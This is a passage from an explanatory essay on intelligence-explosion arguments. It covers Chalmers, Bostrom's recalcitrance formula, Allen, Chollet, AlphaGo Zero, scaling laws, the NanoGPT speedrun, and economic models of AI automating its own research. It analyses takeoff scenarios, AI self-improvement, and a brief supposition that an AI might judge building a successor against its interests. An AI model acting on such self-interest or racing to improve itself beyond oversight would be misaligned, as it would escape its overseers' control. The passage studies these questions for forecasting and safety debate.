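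Chalmers replied that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a larger gain next time. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can have large effects, but not that those effects grow at each step. Turing also built on the work of earlier mathematicians, and a later designer as clever as Turing might find that others had already discovered the best ideas within reach.

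Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its interests. Either would prevent superhuman AI without showing that it was hard to build.

Chalmers also noted that the chain could in principle start with a seed AI well below human level. But people are the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence, and he didn't think it obvious that anything less intelligent could do it. If nothing less intelligent can, all the work of reaching human level comes before the chain begins.

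### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the speed of the later steps in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom separated the difficulty of reaching human level from the difficulty of going beyond it, and wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement to the system takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the formula is true by definition, so it can't be evidence for a fast or slow rise. But people who use it have to say whether they expect the effort or the difficulty to change.

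Suppose a human-level AI scores 100 points, and a team does 100 units of work a year. Until the AI reaches human level, each point takes 10 units, so the team gains 10 points a year and gets there in ten years. After that, the AI also works on its own design, contributing as many units a year as it has points. The table shows how long the next three doublings take under different assumptions about recalcitrance.

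| Intelligence | Recalcitrance falls to 1 and stays there | Recalcitrance rises from 10 in proportion to intelligence | Recalcitrance rises from 10 with the square of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 4.9 months | 5.9 years | 9.1 years |
| 200 to 400 | 6.1 months | 14.9 years | 45 years |
| 400 to 800 | 7.1 months | 34 years | 206 years |

If recalcitrance falls to 1, the AI takes ten years to reach human level but only eighteen months more to reach eight times that level. Because recalcitrance stays constant after its fall, the doublings get a little slower as the team's fixed contribution becomes unimportant, settling at just over eight months each.

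The doublings would speed up only if recalcitrance kept falling, as it does in Bostrom's illustration. In it, a project doubles its AI's capability every eighteen months until the AI does as much of the design work as everyone else combined. If recalcitrance keeps halving each time intelligence doubles, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months. Bostrom noted that physical limits would end such growth.

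The middle column of the table illustrates a point from Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). If recalcitrance and optimisation power both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. The AI in the table ends up gaining about 10 points a year, the same rate as before it reached human level, although it is doing most of the work. Bostrom had discussed the possibility of rising recalcitrance, including the tendency to make the easiest improvements first, though Benthall thought he had overlooked it.

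Benthall's more original point is about prediction, which is useful for nearly everything an AI might do. An AI can improve its predictions by editing its own code, but only until its calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. After that it needs better data, and it can't get new data about the world by editing its code. This is a good argument against unlimited improvement on a fixed machine with fixed data. But ruling out superhuman AI would require knowing how far above human level those limits are, which Benthall did not estimate.

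All three columns reach 800 points, but the team in the last one takes about 260 years. A steep rise in recalcitrance could therefore delay superhuman AI beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive, but it would not make superhuman AI impossible. Stopping progress would require something stronger, such as the shrinking series in Chalmers's example.

### Why recalcitrance might fall, or rise

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that the difficulty of improving an AI would fall around human level. One missing idea might hold up a project that has everything else ready, so that the final breakthrough takes the AI from below human level to far above it. The last obstacle might also differ in kind from the work that follows. For example, the first brain emulation might need hundreds of scanning machines, but once it exists, programmers can try changes to the software, such as adding neurons to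 one area.

An AI might also combine specialised methods with a general reasoner and use whichever gives the better answer. While the reasoner is weaker than the specialised methods, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes them, the whole system improves as fast as the reasoner does.

The other reasons involve resources that become useful when the software is good enough. Bostrom imagined an AI that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old does but reads at a computer's speed, finishing the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its architecture might be very hard to improve, but the library's knowledge is already there to be read. Hardware could be just as easy to add. A project whose AI runs on one personal computer could run thousands of copies for a million dollars.

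But Bostrom noted that the first human-level AI might already need an expensive supercomputer, so increasing its computing power a thousandfold would be expensive too. Recalcitrance could also rise again after a fall, once programmers have removed the worst inefficiencies and tested the most promising designs. Regulation might raise it too. Bostrom concluded that the step from human-level to superhuman AI was more likely to take minutes to years than decades, but he did not rule out decades.

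A commenter on the reading-group guide raised a strong objection to the Library of Congress example by asking why an AI that could read so quickly would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, a project that could cheaply use more computers would probably have done so already. Later events support the objection, since developers trained large language models on a large part of the public web long before the models could match people at most intellectual work. Unread knowledge was therefore a poor reason to expect a sudden rise once AI reached human level, although an AI can still gain from data it generates itself.

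Another comment observed that in two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms, progress only looks hard and was easy all along. In the two-part AI, the general reasoner improves at the same pace throughout. Its rise would surprise people, but its designers would not have found their work any easier.

Even if recalcitrance didn't fall, Bostrom expected optimisation power to increase, first because promising results attract money and researchers, and later because the AI does more of the work. The point where it does most of the work is the "crossover". The guide uses an example to show how far away this can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements come only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, a project has to produce nearly everything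 its own progress depends on.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought the difficulty would rise long before anyone got that far. In October 2011, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

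They expect slow progress on the brain because of a "complexity brake", which in Bostrom's terms is a rise in recalcitrance. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had criticised his 2005 book without dealing with its arguments. His main answer on complexity was that the brain's design must fit in the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and only about half of that concerns the brain. He argued that the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating a much smaller number of patterns. If so, researchers who understand one pattern do not have to start again with the next.

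The genome limits how much design information a newborn brain can contain, but not how much work it takes to discover what that information does, because a short program can be extremely hard to understand from its output. Kurzweil was right that a catalogue of every neuron would overstate the size of the design, but this leaves open how long the research will take.

Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, gave a different answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). Scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand, so an emulation might reach human level despite the brake. That may be true, but such an emulation is also the best example of a method that may not be extendible, because its makers might need to understand it to take it beyond human level.

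In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity "might one day occur", so their objection is to Kurzweil's date. Their argument is mostly about reaching human-level AI. It applies to the step from human-level to superhuman AI only if improving an AI also requires an ever more detailed understanding of brains.

### Chollet on brains and surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

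Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of body, upbringing, tools and culture, and that improving the brain alone cannot increase it indefinitely. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words and no books. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. Chollet concluded that a superhuman brain in ordinary surroundings would achieve little more than a clever person does.

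Yudkowsky's best reply was that the differences between people are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds. Even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no brain can. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size, so his achievements are little evidence of what such a brain could do.

Chollet also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and inferred that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. A rule that starts from even odds and adjusts them to the results will do nearly as well with that coin after a few hundred tosses, and far better with most others. The theorem averages over worlds without any pattern, where past tosses don't help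 predict the next one. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others.

The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view came from Go. People had built up knowledge of the game over centuries. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, began with a large collection of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and became far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. So a machine did not need human culture to master Go. But a Go program can generate all its own experience, because the board and the rules are the entire environment. An AI used to improve medicine has to wait to see how patients respond. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between the two kinds of problem, but results come back more slowly in medicine.

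Chollet's other main argument was about science, which he considered the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, yet Chollet thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, despite an enormous increase in effort. Economists later measured a similar decline in output per researcher. He gave the general reason in an interview, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, saying that recursive self-improvement is real but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

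Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent pace of science, but blamed it on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI. He gave little evidence for this explanation, and his agreement is a large concession, because the record would look the same if science were getting harder. His argument about bottlenecks was stronger. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for their computers. They would lose 95% of the speedup but still do fifty years of work in one.

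Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long period. He thought that no single AI could design a better one, any more than a single person can. His objection is therefore about the speed of the later work and who does it. Yudkowsky replied that a group's size can be a poor guide to its ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people at chess who chose their moves together over the internet.

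By then, Yudkowsky had also shifted his emphasis. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was only one part of a broader question about how an AI's abilities grow with more resources and better design. Go programs had improved extremely quickly without anything he would call a seed AI. That matters for the original dispute because it means an AI's abilities can rise quickly without a program that redesigns itself.

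### Problems that grow hard

Another objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, the work grows so steeply that a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only slightly larger cases. On this view, a superhuman AI would be only slightly better than people at the problems that matter, and so would make little difference.

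The writer Gwern Branwen rebutted this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases of a problem exactly, which few people need to do. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible length. Go is also formally very hard, but computers play it far better than people do.

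A small advantage in ability can also produce a large advantage in results. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. On those figures, Komodo would win about 94% of games, ignoring draws, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen found the same pattern among animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, and humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Humans took over the planet even though each extra neuron seems to have added less ability than the one before.

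Branwen also discussed a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam that would rule out successive gains in intelligence. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and each later generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

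As Branwen pointed out, the AI could do better than that by copying itself. The calculation also gives each designer a fixed amount of computing. If a mind of level *N* takes *N*² units of computing in total, 100 units are enough for level 10, 400 for level 20 and 10,000 for level 100. Each level takes more computing than the last, but there is no maximum level, so how far the designers get depends on how much computing they can obtain.

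## 2012 to 2022: short programs and long training

More computing power also changed the field in practice. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Most of the method was decades old, but they ran it on two graphics processors for about a week, which let them train a much larger network than usual. Over the next ten years this approach, deep learning, took over most of AI and changed what people have to build. Programmers write a fairly short training program, and most of the system's skills come from the data and computing power they give it.

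### 600 lines of code and 124 million numbers

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because other people have rebuilt it in public. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a version called nanoGPT, with about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for the training. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. Training goes roughly like this:

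1. The program sets the parameters to random values.
2. It runs the model on a passage of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word).
3. It measures the error and calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce it.
4. It moves every parameter slightly and repeats the process on more text, for billions of tokens.

nanoGPT's 600 lines of code take up about 30 kilobytes. At two bytes each, the model's parameters take up 248 megabytes, about 8,000 times as much. The model learns grammar and facts from web pages instead of having them typed in, which is close to Turing's plan for a child machine taught by a teacher. In 1998 Hanson argued that half a dozen big insights would fit on one page, and nanoGPT's code would fit on about a dozen pages.

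The comparison shows that the content came from training, but it is a poor measure of how hard the design was. Changing three settings, including the number of layers (from 12 to 48), turns the smallest GPT-2 into the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. This makes the learned part twelve times as big with almost no extra design work.

But the line count understates the work involved. The 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a large software library that many people have spent years writing, and they don't include the work of collecting and filtering the text. They also leave out the designs that failed, and a short program can come from decades of trying other programs.

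### AlphaGo Zero

Language models learn from human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human examples, which made it a better test of whether a good design can replace accumulated knowledge. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a board position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. The program improves it in a loop:

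1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to choose which moves to explore. This search usually finds better moves than the network would alone.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and stores the search results and the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both.
4. The better network guides the next round of searches.

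AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

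The team also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. Design changes also helped, with a newer type of network adding more than 600 points to the program's rating and merging two networks into one adding about 600 more. A player rated 600 points above an opponent wins about 97% of games.

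AlphaGo Zero's training resembled recursive self-improvement in that each network helped produce the training data for the next. People wrote the learning procedure, and it stayed the same throughout, so the system became better at Go but not at designing Go programs.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. The program used none of the knowledge about Go that people had built up over centuries, and played better without it. DeepMind pulled far ahead of everyone else without a market of companies supplying it with specialised parts. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than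 his own position.

Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. Most useful software combines a great many of these tools, and managing the combination is the hard part. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was another good tool, but that its addition was little evidence of how many tools a general AI would need.

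He was right that success at one game can't settle that question. Yudkowsky had already conceded that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people needed centuries to learn to play it well. He suggested that Hanson might now have to assume that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. Protein folding is an example. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with it, but a program can't discover how real proteins fold by playing against itself. AlphaFold, which made DeepMind's breakthrough on the problem in 2020, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

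One reader who found Hanson more convincing suggested a fairer test than a single game. If AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex, that would count in Yudkowsky's favour.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

In a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually do better than programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built in such knowledge, and it had helped only for a while. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only the methods for finding and storing knowledge, and to let the machine find the knowledge.

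Sutton's essay is clearly an argument against Cyc. It supports seed AI less than it may seem to, because he attributed most of the progress to cheaper computing rather than to brilliant designs. The essay also relies on examples he chose himself and includes no measurements.

The next year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their prediction error fell smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and computing power increased. These regularities became known as scaling laws. Some of the error cannot be removed, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the amount of computing used in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured *a* at 0.093 for small modern models. At that value, ten times the computing removes about 19%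 of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the computing.

Those are steeply diminishing returns, but the computing used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, fast enough to halve the error in just over five years. Small reductions in error also brought abilities that people valued. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design. It could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that many of the same things could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple standard design with a lot of computing had beaten many kinds of specialised programs.

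By the reader's test, this supports Yudkowsky, because capability had risen greatly while the design stayed simple. But GPT-3 had learned nearly everything it knew from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned without human examples.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers who followed Kaplan's advice were building models too large for their data. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat an earlier model that used about the same amount of computing but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data. The team trained more than 400 models to find a new one-sentence rule, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion.

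### Few insights or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI needed a few large insights or thousands of small ones. Researchers can now partly check this for language models. An earlier study estimated that better methods reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

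The largest candidate was the transformer, a 2017 design in which each word can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries everything forward in a limited memory. The team removed newer features from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most features saved less than half the computing. The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern design would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the team measured 7.9 times.

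The team then trained both designs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
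| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the gain, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence, and the transformer is a strong candidate for such an example.

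One reason for caution is that the 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Another is that researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements could account for some of the difference. Counting the transformer as a single innovation is generous, because it combined ideas such as attention and residual connections that other researchers had worked out in the preceding years.

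The transformer's advantage also depended on computing power. For a small training run of about 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in methods might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Even a brilliant program would have gained little from the transformer, the insight that mattered most, if it ran on a small computer. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In one calculation, the same series of ever larger transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but no more efficient relative to a slightly simpler transformer.

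Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had suggested that data might account for most of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At the largest scale they tried, which was still small, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, well short of the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

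This is consistent with the table, because the transformer was already standard in 2019. It also gives some support to the view that content matters more than architecture, though the content improved in a way Lenat had not planned. People collected far more text and trained other programs to pick out the useful parts. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection of text, and that better designs may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

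### A contest to train GPT-2 faster

A public contest shows how much faster training can get when the data and hardware are fixed. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the time fell from an initial 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors set 77 records, four of them with help from AI agents. Wang (2026) reported a further cut in June, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, about 35 times as fast as the first run.

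METR sorted the records by how original they were. Tuning, software upgrades and moderately clever adaptations produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold improvement up to March. For example, one contributor gained 30% by switching to newly released software. A few ideas were more original. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting the parameters during training, which developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

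The gains also got smaller. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached about 3 minutes by January 2025 and then stayed near there until July. The first 20 records made training about 15 times as fast, an average gain of roughly 14% per record. The next 57 only doubled the speed, an average gain of a little over 1% per record. Hanson had described this pattern in 1998, in which people make the easiest improvements first.

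The early records came quickly partly because most of the first 20 used techniques that other researchers had already published. A third of the later records introduced something new. Nobody logged how many hours each record took or how many attempts failed, so the contest doesn't provide a value for *h*, the rise in difficulty from one improvement to the next.

The contest could hardly have looked like anything but thousands of small insights at work, because it began seven years after the transformer and its rules exclude better data and larger models. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach found no change in the contest that clearly becomes more valuable with scale, and estimated progress at about 1.6-fold a year.

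Outside the contest, people can change everything at once. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of ten, as Gundlach estimates, better software and data account for a factor of about sixty.

Whether progress came from few changes or many depends on the period and the scale. Over eleven years of rapidly growing budgets, one design change, the transformer, outweighed everything else in the accounts of progress. Within a settled design, progress came from dozens of people making small changes. Neither record shows whether superhuman AI needs another change as large as the transformer, or how long it would take to find one.

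### Weaker systems first

The success of scaling made another view of the later steps more plausible. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that AIs that are fairly good at improving themselves will come before one that is very good at it. He expected the weaker systems to be useful enough that companies would invest heavily in them and make the easy improvements. By the time a very capable system arrived, the world would have changed a great deal and many competitors would be close behind.

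Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast. In his picture, the work of improving AI passes gradually from people to machines, with no single seed system, and the total amount of work can't be inferred from the order in which systems appear.

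The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, because almost every technology has worse versions before better ones. But the interval between them can be short. Fermi's pile, for example, could sustain a reaction with 57 layers but not with 56. Christiano must therefore also assume that weaker systems will be worth a lot of money and stay in use long enough for investors to respond. On this view, AlphaGo is only weak evidence for sudden jumps, because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before DeepMind did.

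Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that weaker systems would transform the economy first, because regulation and slow adoption could keep output growing at an ordinary rate until an AI was powerful enough for neither to matter. Christiano wanted predictions that someone could check sooner, but the two struggled to find an event they clearly disagreed about.

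They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, so the result favors his view by a factor of about two. This is modest evidence, and it bears more on the speed of AI progress in mathematics than on whether weak self-improvement comes long before strong.

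### Scoring the 2008 debate

By then many people were asking who had been right in 2008. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that systems like GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for, and that Hanson's view implied they should not exist. In 2023 one reader went through some 700 pages of the debate to see what each had predicted, and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better. Other readers disputed several of the verdicts.

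| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Main objection or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky was right that it is not | Cyc still has customers |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Both men had been very unsure about dates |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | Hanson was right that they can | Developers still train most large models from scratch |
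| Does AI need huge computing power? | Hanson, who had put more weight on hardware | Better methods might have needed much less |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | AlphaGo Zero did without it |
| Will it take many small insights? | Hanson, on one reading | The transformer is a simple idea |

The evidence on computing power counts most strongly against Yudkowsky. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but anyone who believed it would have been surprised by the following years, when nearly every large advance used far more computing power than the one before.

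The dispute about sharing is partly about whether it means sharing methods or sharing what a model has learned. Methods spread very easily, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Yudkowsky had instead expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them. What a model has learned is harder to share. Researchers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters, but this usually works only if both began as copies of the same model.

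One commenter thought deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways, which is probably the fairest verdict. Hanson expected broad ability to require a lot of separate engineering for different skills, but one training program produced many skills at once. Yudkowsky expected progress to come mostly from a better understanding of intelligence, but developers made a lot of progress by training larger models that they didn't understand.

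Yudkowsky later made that lack of understanding central to his account. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters, but they can't say what most of the resulting numbers do.

This undermines part of the original idea of a seed AI, which was supposed to understand its own source code and rewrite it. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected such a system to stall until it understood its architecture. A language model can read the 600 lines that define and train a small GPT-2 without much difficulty, but those lines don't show how the trained model translates a sentence. To produce a better version of itself, a model would have to propose a change to the program or the data, pay for a training run, and test the result, as its makers do.

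## 2020 to 2026: economic models of the work that remains

Improving a model by this kind of trial and error is research, and economists already had data on how research gets harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which compared growth in research effort with growth in its results in several industries. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

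Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about chips without this figure. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those years, so each doubling needed about 15% more research than the previous one. If programs running on those chips had done the research, as Yudkowsky imagined, each doubling would have taken about 57% as long as the previous one, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the US economy, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort has to double about every thirteen years to keep productivity growing at a steady rate. Returns to research, *r*, are about 5 for chips and about 1/3 for the whole economy. The chip calculation also assumes that a denser chip makes a proportionately better chip designer, and it leaves out the time it takes to build a factory.

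### An equation for software that does research

The usual model for AI adapts one that Jones published in 1995. Call the level of software *A* and the amount of research labour *L*. Software then improves at the rate

*A′* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β),

where ^ means "to the power of". The number λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

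Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

*A′*/*A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β).

Each time *A* doubles, three things follow:

1. The amount of AI labour doubles, which makes research 2^λ times as fast. This is the speed factor, *g*.
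2. The next doubling needs 2^β times as much work. This is the difficulty factor, *h*.
3. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, and *r* = log *g* / log *h* = λ/β.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before, and *r* is 1.2. If β is 0.75 instead, each takes about 1.11 times as long, and *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 3.7 years in the first case and 8.3 years in the second. The next ten take 1.9 years in the first case and almost 24 in the second.

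A forecaster can estimate *r* without knowing λ and β separately. Adding researchers raises the growth rate of software, and it falls as ideas get harder to find. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the two effects must have cancelled out, which happens when *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *r* can therefore be estimated from years in which people did all the research, but this assumes that research will get harder for AI researchers in the same way as it did for people.

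### Davidson's two models

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" framework for forecasting how quickly AI would take over the economy. In this model, an AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than a year. People do nearly all of the research at the start and machines gradually take it over, so the model has no seed AI.

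Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, examines what would happen after that handover if AI did all the research and nobody added any computers. The machines needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably many millions. They estimated that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, and guessed that with so many AI researchers at work it might double every month or two.

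That guess depends on how efficiently the first AI systems do research. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected this handicap to shrink quickly as the software needed less computation.

What happens next depends on *r*. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the software still becomes 32 times as good in ten months. If *r* is 3, the doublings take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Society could struggle to cope with even the slowing case, because the AI would already be very capable when the doublings began.

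### Why the estimates of *r* disagree

Eth and Davidson thought *r* was probably above 1. Much of their evidence came from Epoch AI, which had compared the falling cost of training image-recognition systems with the growing number of researchers in the field. Later estimates include those by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of these estimates and adds one for the cost of running AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate for AI research as a whole.

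| What the estimate covers | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – |
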